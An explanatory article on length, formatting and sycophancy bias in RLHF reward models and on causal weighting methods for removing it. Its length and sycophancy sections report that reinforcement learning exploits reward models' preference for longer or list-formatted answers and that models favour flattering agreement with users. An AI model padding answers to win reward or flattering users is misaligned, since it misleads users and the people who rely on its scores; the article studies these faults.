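# Reweighting preference data to remove length, style and sycophancy bias from reward models

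## Reward models and the surface cues in preference data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is supposed to measure how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train assistants such as ChatGPT through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train the reward model itself on comparisons in which people, or language models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Length, bullet points and agreement with the user can all help predict which response was picked. A reward model that learns these cues may score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

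Causal inference has several weighting methods for data in which two things are correlated but neither causes the other. The best known are propensity scores, inverse probability weighting and entropy balancing. Whether these methods can remove length, style and sycophancy bias from a reward model is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how the preference comparisons are produced and how training uses them.

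### How preference pairs come about

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

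Preference labels, often called "human feedback," can come from paid annotators, forum users or language models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs (nine responses give 36). When annotators instead rate responses, say from 1 to 5, developers usually keep only which response scored higher, not by how much. One popular dataset takes answers from the Stack Exchange forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, GPT-4 graded four responses to each prompt, each from a different language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline collection, in which developers gather all the comparisons before training starts, from online collection, in which they keep adding new ones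 as the model changes.

None of these procedures randomly assigns which response will be longer or contain a list. They use the responses as the models or forum users wrote them, so differences in length and layout come with other differences between the responses.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between the two scores:

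P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible on average over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability of the observed label is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13, so the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong.

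This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Adding the same amount to both scores, based on the prompt alone, therefore leaves the predicted preference unchanged (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). The formula also has no term for quality, so a model can lower the loss by using any property that differs between the two responses and helps to predict the label, whatever the reason for the connection.

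### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning the scores change the language model itself. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model produces response y, and π₀ the same probability before this stage of training. The aim is to maximise

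average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one, and β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The ideal trained model is thus the old model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. Real training runs only approximate it, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO).

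Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, skips the separate reward model. The trick, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also walks through, is to read the exact solution backwards. Solving it for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and the Z(x) terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

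loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))).

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. The language model then has an implicit reward, which can pick up the same surface cues because it is learned from the same pairs through the same formula.

### Length

The standard measurements of length bias come from Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*. They took three open datasets with different kinds of label and measured how often the chosen response was the longer one. They trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled batches of eight responses to the same prompt from a language model, and measured the correlation between score and length within each batch. They then ran PPO against these reward models.

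| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Correlation of score with length | Mean response length before and after PPO (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering) | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Forum upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD (conversation) | Generated by prompting | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The skew in the data is mild, but the correlations are strong, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the step from one to the other as amplification. Oddly, WebGPT has the weakest skew and the strongest correlation, so the share of pairs that the longer response wins can't be the whole explanation.

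Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the model never became confident either way. The longer response had won in the overwhelming majority of pairs on which it did become confident, and the shorter response had won in most of the pairs it got confidently wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few features the model learned easily. On WebGPT, its accuracy on held-out pairs reached only 61.5%, not far above the 55.7% achieved by counting words.

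Reinforcement learning then exploited the reward models' preference for length. When the researchers compared responses of similar length before and after PPO, only 2% of the total gain in score remained on WebGPT, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on hitting a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, almost exactly what PPO achieved with the real reward models. This is good evidence that those reward models contributed little besides a preference for length, but weak evidence about what people want, because the judges were language models simulating human annotators and may share that preference.

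These numbers come from older, smaller datasets, and the length skew varies a good deal between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are only about 2.9 words longer on average. *PIKA* (2025) describes a newer synthetic dataset in which a reward model picked the best of five responses. Chosen responses were 7.5% longer than rejected ones, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The skew is much larger in a collection of GPT-4 verdicts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where preferred responses averaged 325 words and the others 239, according to *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

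### Formatting and agreement

Length is the easiest cue to count. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates other cues with simple pairs of responses to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. In the formatting pair, one response reads "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." The other puts the same three benefits in a numbered list and adds no information.

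For sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, the plain response is "Exercise provides multiple health benefits as shown by research". The altered one opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the question as insightful. The cue does more harm when the user has voiced an opinion. In one of the same study's test prompts, the user asks whether modern art isn't just lazy compared with classical techniques, and a model that agrees gives up a judgement as well as adding flattery. A later section covers how strongly reward models favour such answers, because the evidence is more mixed than it is for length.

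In preference data, responses with lists or bold text tend to be preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which many leading open reward models were trained. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found the same preference among users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred responses and 31.7% of the others. In the AlpacaEval data, with GPT-4 as judge, bold text appeared in 42.8% of preferred responses and 16.8% of the others.

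Zhang and colleagues tested reward models for format bias with 200 pairs of responses for bold text and 200 for lists. The responses in each pair were identical except that one had its bold text or list removed. A model with no format bias should score each version higher about half the time. FsfairX, an open Bradley–Terry reward model, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the list version higher in 68.5%. Very little data can produce this bias. The team removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, then added back pairs in which the formatted response was always preferred. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 88% for bold text and from 51% to 77.5% for lists.

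Reinforcement learning can amplify a modest preference for lists. If a reward model learned nothing from the Skywork sample except a fixed bonus b for lists, the Bradley–Terry loss would be smallest at σ(b) = 0.655, which makes b about 0.64. In the exact solution for reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their DPO runs, that bonus multiplies the odds of a response with a list over one without by exp(6.4), or roughly 600. Annotators who favour lists two to one don't necessarily want a model that writes almost nothing else. No real training run goes as far as the exact solution, and a real reward model responds to much else besides lists.

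### RM-Bench: substance against style

Ordinary preference data rarely shows whether a long response won because it was long or because it was better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that avoids this problem by fixing which response is correct and varying the style separately. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and each prompt has a good response and a bad one. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote an accurate answer and then a version with a deliberate factual error, and human annotators checked both.

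Each response then comes in three styles: a detailed answer with Markdown formatting (headings, bold, lists), the same content in plain text, and a short summary of the key information. Pairing every style of the good response with every style of the bad one gives nine comparisons, which the benchmark sorts into three splits.

| Good response ↓ / Bad response → | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
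|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

On the Easy split, the good response is also the longer or better formatted one, so favoring style helps a reward model pick correctly. On Normal, the two responses match in style. On Hard, the bad response is the longer or better formatted one, so the reward model has to score the plainer response higher to be right. A model unaffected by style would do about equally well on all three splits, while one that scored only style would get 100% on Easy, around 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

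Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score when the benchmark came out, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It therefore did worse than chance on Hard, where style favors the wrong answer. Its Hard scores in mathematics and code were 28.4% and 30.7%. Language models trained with DPO can show the same pattern when their implicit reward is used to score answers: tulu-2-dpo-13b scored 86.9% on Easy and 37.7% on Hard. In one of the paper's examples, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence on Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

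Across a small set of language models trained with PPO, RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with performance on downstream tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older benchmark RewardBench. The result is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that the Hard split measures real-world harm. RM-Bench also varies only length and Markdown, so its scores don't show whether a reward model favors sycophancy.

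The gap has narrowed since. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5% on the three splits for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs. Length is still a problem, though, and correcting too strongly for a surface cue like this reverses the error. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including this one, on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of ordinary length (171 words on average), and then with the same correct answer padded to 477 words. An older model rewarded the padding, while several of the newer ones penalised it so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

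### Associations and effects

In the preference datasets described so far, longer responses tend to be the chosen ones. This association doesn't establish whether length itself has an *effect* on the choice. The terms for distinguishing association from effect are easiest to learn through an example more familiar than language models.

Suppose a school wants to know whether private tutoring raises exam marks. Each pupil has two possible marks, the one she would get with a tutor and the one she would get without. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect of tutoring on her is the difference between them. The school can only ever see one of the two marks, because each pupil either had a tutor or didn't.

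Suppose there are 50 struggling pupils, who would get 50 marks alone and 60 with a tutor, and 50 strong pupils, who would get 80 alone and 90 with a tutor. Parents mostly hire tutors for children who need them, so 40 of the struggling pupils have a tutor and only 10 of the strong ones do. The tutored pupils average 66 marks and the untutored pupils average 74, so tutoring appears to lower marks by 8 even though it would raise every pupil's mark by 10.

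Prior ability is a *confounder* here because it influences both who gets a tutor and what mark they get. This creates an association between tutoring and marks that tutoring did not cause. When we compare pupils of similar ability, the 10-mark difference reappears among both strong and struggling pupils.

Comparing like with like can also go wrong. Suppose tutoring works entirely by getting pupils to do more homework. Homework is then a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to outcome. If the school compares only pupils who did the same amount of homework, tutoring will appear to have no benefit, because the school has held fixed the means by which tutoring works. Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its causal role, which correlations alone do not reveal.

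In a preference pair, the *exposure* (the counterpart of having a tutor) might be that the first response is longer, and the outcome that it is chosen. The potential outcomes are the labels the pair would receive if we could change the length and nothing else. A likely confounder is the strength of the model that wrote each response. If stronger models tend to write both longer and more accurate answers, longer answers will win more often even if annotators ignore length. A likely mediator is information. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, in which case part of the "length effect" is what the annotators were supposed to reward.

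A cue's effect on annotators' labels can differ from its effect on a reward model's scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that correlations cannot isolate a single feature's influence on the score, because features occur together, so they had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one cue at a time while keeping the rest as steady as possible. On these counterfactual pairs, the five cues they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The human figure comes from only 100 pairs per cue, and a rewrite never changes exactly one thing. Even so, the opposite signs suggest that the reward models had learned from the natural data to favor cues that people did not favor when shown them more or less in isolation.

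Unlike in the school example, both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and their order in the record is arbitrary or can be made so by shuffling. The prompt's topic or difficulty therefore cannot explain why the first response is longer than the second, or why it wins. The prompt can change how much length matters, since a request for a proof and a request for a capital city call for different answers, but anything that confounds the effect of length must differ between the two responses. Propensity scores and the weights built from them can adjust only for measured differences, but the most important difference, which response is actually better, is what the reward model is meant to predict.

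## How propensity scores, inverse weighting and entropy balancing work on preference pairs

A propensity score is the probability of receiving an exposure, given the measured covariates. In the tutoring example, a struggling pupil has an 80% chance of having a tutor and a strong pupil has a 20% chance. Inverse probability weighting multiplies each pupil's count by one over her probability of having a tutor if she had one, or of not having one if she didn't. A strong pupil with a tutor counts five times (1/0.2), and a struggling pupil with a tutor counts 1.25 times (1/0.8). After weighting, the tutored pupils average 75 marks and the untutored ones 65, which recovers the true effect of 10 marks. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* calls the weighted data a "pseudo-population" in which the exposure no longer depends on the measured covariates.

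The exposure is harder to define in a preference pair than in the case of having a tutor. Researchers can treat at least three things as the exposure: the whole text of a response, whether anyone labelled it, or a single cue such as length. Each choice leads to a different propensity score and removes a different bias, so a good result with one doesn't carry over to the others.

### The text, the labelling and the cue

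Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, treat the whole text as the exposure. Their data are single texts, each with a numerical outcome such as a reader's rating, rather than pairs. Readers often choose what they read, which can confound the ratings. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely to engage with it and to rate it well, so hateful text can look popular. Crowdsourcing platforms that assign texts to readers at random avoid this confounding, and each text's propensity is then known.

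Even with random assignment, the texts in the data differ from those a newly trained language model would write. Lin and colleagues correct for this by weighting each rating by the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability in the data. Suppose half the texts in the data are long and the new model writes long ones 80% of the time. If the texts are otherwise alike, each long text gets a weight of 1.6 and each short one 0.4, and the weighted average rating estimates how readers would rate the new model's output. These weights don't remove readers' preference for long answers, because length is part of the text and causes higher ratings if readers like it.

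Weights for labelling correct for the fact that chatbot users react to only some of the responses they get. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) defines the propensity score as the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular response. It weights by the inverse of this probability because users tend to react to responses they feel strongly about. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, uses the copy button as an example. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so a response that nobody copied may still have been satisfactory.

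This second method estimates, for each uncopied response, the chance that the user liked it anyway. It differs from ordinary inverse weighting because the missing feedback also hides the outcome. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user liked a response and, independently, a 20% chance that the user is in a position to copy anything. The chance that the user liked an uncopied response is then 0.6 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.2), or about 55%. For a factual question, where the chance of being in a position to copy might be 90%, the same formula gives 13%. Training then treats the uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked, in those proportions.

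Inverse weighting for comparisons comes from marketing. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) studied purchases from an online wine shop, where a comparison between two wines exists only if the customer noticed both. They model the probability of noticing both as the product of the probabilities of noticing each wine, and weight each comparison by the inverse of that product. If two popular wines each have a 50% chance of being noticed, a comparison between them gets a weight of 4. For two obscure wines with a 10% chance each, the weight is 100.

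Such weights do little for most of the preference datasets in the previous section. If developers send every pair to an annotator or a judge model, every pair has the same chance of getting a label, so the weights are all equal and change nothing. Forum upvotes are an exception, because an answer that few people saw had few chances to collect votes.

Removing length bias requires treating length as the exposure. The propensity score is then the probability that the first response in a pair is longer, given the other measured differences between the two responses. Inverse weighting with this score removes the association between length and those other differences in the weighted data.

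### Weighting 1,000 pairs by which response is longer

Suppose we have 1,000 preference pairs, and the longer response is better in 700 of them. Annotators choose the longer response 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, so it wins 665 + 120 = 785 times. This 78.5% win rate is partly due to longer responses being better more often and partly due to the annotators' preference for length.

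The first step is to choose covariates that are confounders rather than mediators. The language model that wrote each response is a good candidate, because the developers choose the model before it writes anything. Whether a response contains a worked step is more doubtful, since that may be a mediator. The covariates must exclude the preference label. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (Hainmueller, 2012) quotes a rule from earlier work on matching that allows any function of the covariates "so long as we do not consult *Y*", where *Y* is the outcome, which here is the label. We can call weights that obey this rule *input weights*.

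The only covariate in this example is which response is better, and we know it for every pair. That is unrealistic outside tasks with checkable answers, but it shows weighting under the most favorable conditions.

The propensity model takes a particular form on preference pairs. Write A = 1 if the first response is longer and A = 0 if the second is, and let d stand for the covariates of the first response minus those of the second. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so swapping them should turn the propensity e into 1 − e. A logistic regression on the differences, with no constant term, does exactly that:

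e(d) = P(A = 1 | d) = σ(γ · d).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with "longer" in place of "preferred". The prompt can affect the propensity only by changing how much a difference between the two responses matters. For example, a stronger model might write much more than a weaker one on proofs but hardly more on trivia. In the 1,000 pairs, d is +1 when the first response is better and −1 when the second is. The fitted γ is 0.85, so the propensity is 0.7 when d is +1 and 0.3 when d is −1.

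The plain weight is 1/e when the first response is longer and 1/(1 − e) when the second is. A pair in which the longer response is better gets 1/0.7 = 1.43, and a pair in which it is worse gets 1/0.3 = 3.33. *Stabilised* weights replace the 1 in the numerator with the overall share of pairs that had the same exposure. For a yes-or-no exposure and shuffled order, that share is one half, so stabilising halves the weights to 0.714 and 1.667 and leaves their ratio unchanged. The stabilised weights average 1, so the total weight of the 1,000 pairs stays at 1,000.

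The weights then multiply the terms of the Bradley–Terry loss:

weighted loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · [−log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))] / Σᵢ wᵢ.

A pair with weight 1.667 has the same effect on the reward model's parameters as 1.667 ordinary pairs. Chen and colleagues maximise a likelihood weighted in this way, with a penalty on large parameters. To save computation, they sample comparisons in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights reward-model training examples under the Bradley–Terry loss, but doesn't derive the weights from propensity scores.

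Before training, we should check whether the weights have balanced the covariates. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference in a covariate's average between the two exposure groups, divided by the covariate's standard deviation. In our example, the first response is better in 70% of the pairs where it is longer and 30% of the pairs where it is shorter, so the standardised difference is 0.87 before weighting. After weighting, it is zero. In medical work, *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (Stoumpou, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1 as the threshold for good balance.

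| | Pairs | Longer response chosen | Stabilised weight | Pairs after weighting | Longer response chosen after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 700 | 665 | 0.714 | 500 | 475 |
| Longer response is worse | 300 | 120 | 1.667 | 500 | 200 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 785 (78.5%) | | 1,000 | 675 (67.5%) |

After weighting, length is independent of quality, but the longer response still wins 67.5% of the time. Annotators choose the worse response in 5% of pairs when the better one is longer and in 40% when it is shorter. Weighting changes the proportion of each kind of pair but not the labels within each row, so the annotators' bias toward length remains. A reward model that could only give a fixed bonus to the longer response would learn a bonus of about 1.3 from the raw pairs and about 0.7 from the weighted pairs.

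Inverse probability weighting did what statisticians developed it to do, which is measure an effect. In the raw data, a response wins 78.5% of the time when it is longer and 21.5% when it is shorter, a difference of 57 points. After weighting, the difference is 35 points, which is the true effect of being longer on these annotators' choices. Medical researchers weight patient records to measure how well a drug works, whereas people who want an unbiased reward model usually want to remove the effect of length.

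### The assumptions behind the weights

Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, list three standard assumptions for inverse probability weighting: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap. A short derivation shows where each one comes in. Let Y be 1 if annotators chose the first response, and let Y(1) be the label that the pair would have received if the first response had been the longer one. Then

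average of A·Y/e(d) = average of A·Y(1)/e(d) = average of P(A = 1 | d) · E[Y(1) | d]/e(d) = average of Y(1).

The first equality follows from consistency, which requires the recorded label to be Y(1) whenever the first response was longer. This presupposes that "the first response had been longer" describes one definite change. But a hundred words of padding and a hundred-word proof both make a response longer, and annotators should react to them differently. The weighted estimate therefore averages over the mixture of padding and substance in the data, and a dataset with a different mixture would have a different "effect of length".

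The second equality requires that there be no unmeasured confounding. Among pairs with the same measured differences d, which response is longer must be unrelated to the labels the pair would have received whichever response were longer. For example, if the covariates record neither model strength nor accuracy, the propensity score can't separate accuracy from length.

In practice the covariate for quality will be an imperfect proxy, such as a grade from another language model. Suppose the proxy picks the better response in 80% of the 1,000 pairs, regardless of length. It then picks the longer response in 620 pairs, so the stabilised weights are 0.806 and 1.316, which balance the proxy perfectly. But the longer response is still truly better in 64% of the weighted pairs, and it still wins 75% of the time. Weighting on this proxy removes only a third as much confounding as weighting on true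 quality, and a balance check on the proxy can't detect what remains.

If the proxy itself favours length, as a language model judge may well do, the problem gets worse and its effects are harder to predict. The longer response will look better too often, and the weights will overcorrect in some pairs and undercorrect in others. The same problem can arise with human graders unless they check answers against something other than their own impression.

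Overlap means that the propensity stays away from 0 and 1. If one model's responses are always longer than another's, the data contain no pairs where they are shorter, and no weighting can recover how annotators would judge such pairs. If such pairs exist but are rare, they get very large weights, a problem covered in a later section.

### When the size of the gap matters

A yes-or-no exposure treats a response that is three words longer the same as one that is 400 words longer. We can use the length gap itself instead, meaning the first response's length minus the second's. The propensity then becomes a density: f(a | x) is how likely a gap of about a words is, given the measured differences x. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, give the usual weight for a continuous exposure as

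w = f(a) / f(a | x),

where f(a) is the density of the gap over all pairs. Here the numerator is more than a convenience. Without it, rare gaps far out in the tails would get enormous weights, and if the gap could take any value, the average weight would be infinite.

Suppose that in every pair a strong and a weak model have each written one response. The strong model's response is 75 words longer on average, with a standard deviation of 100 words and a bell-shaped distribution. With the order shuffled, the strong model's response comes first half the time, and dividing the densities gives a weight of

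w = ½ · (1 + exp(−0.015 · a)),

where a is the strong model's length minus the weak one's. If the strong model wrote 200 words more, the pair gets a weight of 0.52. If the two lengths are equal, the weight is 1. If the strong model wrote 200 words *less*, the weight is 10.5, because such pairs are rare and have to stand in for many that the data lack. After weighting, the distribution of the length gap is the same whichever position the strong model's response occupies, so the gap carries no information about which model wrote what.

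A density is harder to estimate accurately than a probability. The formula above holds only if the gaps are bell-shaped with the same spread everywhere. Real length gaps often have long tails, because a model sometimes refuses in one sentence or writes several pages, and the weights depend most on the tails.

### Entropy balancing

In propensity weighting, we fit a model of the exposure, compute weights from it, and hope that they balance the covariates. Hainmueller points out that the true propensity score would balance them in large samples, but researchers rarely know it, and an estimated score often fails to do so. They then alternate between adjusting the propensity model and checking the balance, sometimes for a long time. His alternative, entropy balancing, writes the desired balance as a set of equations and looks for the weights closest to equal that satisfy them.

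Let cᵢⱼ be the value of property j in pair i, and let mⱼ be the average that we want this property to have after weighting. The problem is to

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ wᵢcᵢⱼ = mⱼ for every j.

The sum Σ w log w is smallest when all n weights equal 1/n. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (Kaul and Kim, 2025) shows that for any other weights, the sum exceeds this minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and the uniform distribution. Reinforcement learning uses the same measure to limit a language model's drift.

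To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λⱼ to each balance constraint and a multiplier μ to the constraint that the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

log wᵢ + 1 + μ + Σⱼ λⱼcᵢⱼ = 0,

and therefore

wᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ λⱼcᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Σⱼ λⱼcₖⱼ).

The weights are exponential in the properties we chose to balance, and they can't be negative. The exact solution for reinforcement learning has the same shape, because it too balances a goal against divergence from a starting point. What remains is to find the λⱼ, which we get by minimising

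log Σᵢ exp(−Σⱼ λⱼ(cᵢⱼ − mⱼ)).

This function is convex, and its slope in the direction of λⱼ is minus the remaining imbalance in property j. At the minimum, every slope is zero, so every constraint holds. With a million pairs and ten constraints, there are only ten unknowns, so finding the minimum takes little compute compared with training a reward model.

Take a dataset in which the length gap is +200 words in 50% of pairs, 0 in 20% and −200 in 30%. The average gap is +40 words, and we want it to be zero. By the formula, a pair's weight is proportional to exp(−λ · gap), so we need

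0.5 · exp(−200λ) = 0.3 · exp(200λ),

which gives λ = 0.00128. The three shares become 0.387, 0.2 and 0.387 before rescaling, and about 39.7%, 20.5% and 39.7% once they add up to one. A single pair with a gap of +200 now counts 0.79 times and one with −200 counts 1.32 times. Pairs with no gap gain slightly, at 1.03. Hainmueller designed the method to make a control group resemble a treated group, but Hainmueller and Xu (2013), in *ebalance*, note that it can also adjust a survey sample to match known facts about a population. Matching the length gaps to a target average of zero is a use of this second sort.

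The example leaves open the order in which we subtract the two responses' lengths. If the order is random, the average difference is already about zero, and there is nothing to correct. An average gap of +40 words therefore requires a rule for the order. If the rule is "strong model minus weak model", the weights depend only on the inputs. If it is "chosen minus rejected", the weights depend on the label, so two pairs with the same responses can get different weights because annotators chose differently. Using the label this way is called *label balancing*, and it breaks the rule against consulting the outcome. It counteracts the annotators' taste for length as well as any real link between length and quality. A later section covers the consequences.

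To use entropy balancing for input weighting, we multiply each pair's length gap by its difference in a covariate and require the weighted average of these products to be zero. This removes the correlation between the length gap and the covariate difference. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* extends Hainmueller's method to continuous exposures in a similar way and reports that its weights reliably remove such correlations, even where weights from an estimated density tend to leave some.

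On the 1,000 pairs, both the exposure and the covariate are +1 or −1, so their product is +1 when the longer response is better and −1 when it is worse. Requiring the weighted average of this product to be zero gives the two groups weights in the ratio 3 to 7. Rescaled to average 1, the weights are 0.714 and 1.667, the same as the stabilised weights from before. The two methods agree here because a propensity model with a single two-valued covariate cannot be misspecified. Entropy balancing therefore also leaves the longer response winning 67.5% of the time.

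No published experiment appears to have used entropy balancing on preference pairs to remove a surface cue from a reward model. Fotouhi and colleagues used a fairly similar technique to study which parts of a language model are responsible for toxic output. They worried that some topics attract both certain kinds of prompt and toxic answers, so they used entropy balancing to adjust for topic in two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They found that responsibility for toxicity was then spread over more of each network. Their work shows that entropy balancing can be applied to text once a neural network has turned it into numbers, but it offers no evidence about length, style or sycophancy in reward models.

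### What each method needs, and how it goes wrong

Inverse probability weighting needs a good model of the exposure. Plaud and colleagues emphasise that errors in this model matter most when the propensity is near 0 or 1. Overestimating a propensity of 0.50 by one percentage point changes the weight from 2 to 1.96, but underestimating a propensity of 0.02 by the same amount changes it from 50 to 100. Standard fitting rewards accurate prediction across the whole dataset, which does little to prevent the second error. Plaud and colleagues propose a training loss that penalises errors near the extremes much more heavily. It did better than standard fitting and covariate balancing on their causal-inference benchmarks, but they did not test it on preference data.

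Entropy balancing needs no model of the exposure, but the analyst must choose which averages to match. Anything left out can stay unbalanced, including other features of the same variable. Suppose the chosen response is 100 words longer than the rejected one in 80% of pairs and 400 words shorter in the other 20%. The average gap is zero, so the method would leave the weights unchanged, and a reward model could still learn that the longer response wins four times out of five. A constraint on the sign of the gap would fix this case. Even perfect balance on the chosen averages removes bias only under assumptions about the outcome, for instance that it is a linear function of those averages. Plaud and colleagues call the theoretical link between balance and bias "often tenuous".

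The constraints may also be impossible to satisfy. If every covariate difference in the data has the same sign as the length difference, no set of positive weights can bring the average product to zero. Kaul and Kim cite a benchmark with 4,802 participants and 58 covariates per study, in which entropy balancing and a close relative could not be applied successfully to over 40% of the studies. Preference data can easily have more covariates. In their experiments, Fotouhi and colleagues represented each prompt as a 768-dimensional vector, which they compressed to 25 dimensions before balancing. Compression makes the equations easier to solve but may discard the difference that needed balancing.

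When exact balance is infeasible, the developer can accept approximate balance, with each average within some tolerance of its target. A loose tolerance keeps the weights nearly equal but leaves confounding in place, and Kaul and Kim note that there is no straightforward way to tune it on held-out data because the true effect is never observed. A propensity model will nearly always return weights, whether or not they balance anything, whereas with entropy balancing the developer at least learns from an infeasible problem that the data can't support the requested comparison.

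Stoumpou and colleagues note that entropy balancing, like propensity scores, adjusts only for measured covariates, even when it balances them exactly.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting models how the exposure came about. A different approach models the outcome directly, by predicting the label from the exposure and the covariates, and then averages the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines the two so that the answer is right, given enough data, if *either* model is right. For the average of Y(1), the chance of choosing the first response if it were the longer one, the estimate is

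average of [ g(d) + A · (Y − g(d))/e(d) ],

where g(d) is the outcome model's prediction for a longer first response and e(d) is the propensity. The first term is the prediction, and the second uses the weighted errors on real pairs to correct it.

In the example of 1,000 pairs, suppose the propensities are correct but the outcome model predicts 0.785 for every pair. The weighted errors average −0.11, so the estimate is 0.785 − 0.11 = 0.675. Now suppose the outcome model is correct, predicting 0.95 when the first response is better and 0.40 when it is worse, but the propensity model wrongly gives 0.5 for every pair. The predictions average 0.675 and the errors average zero within each group whatever weights we use, so the estimate is again 0.675. If both models are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct.

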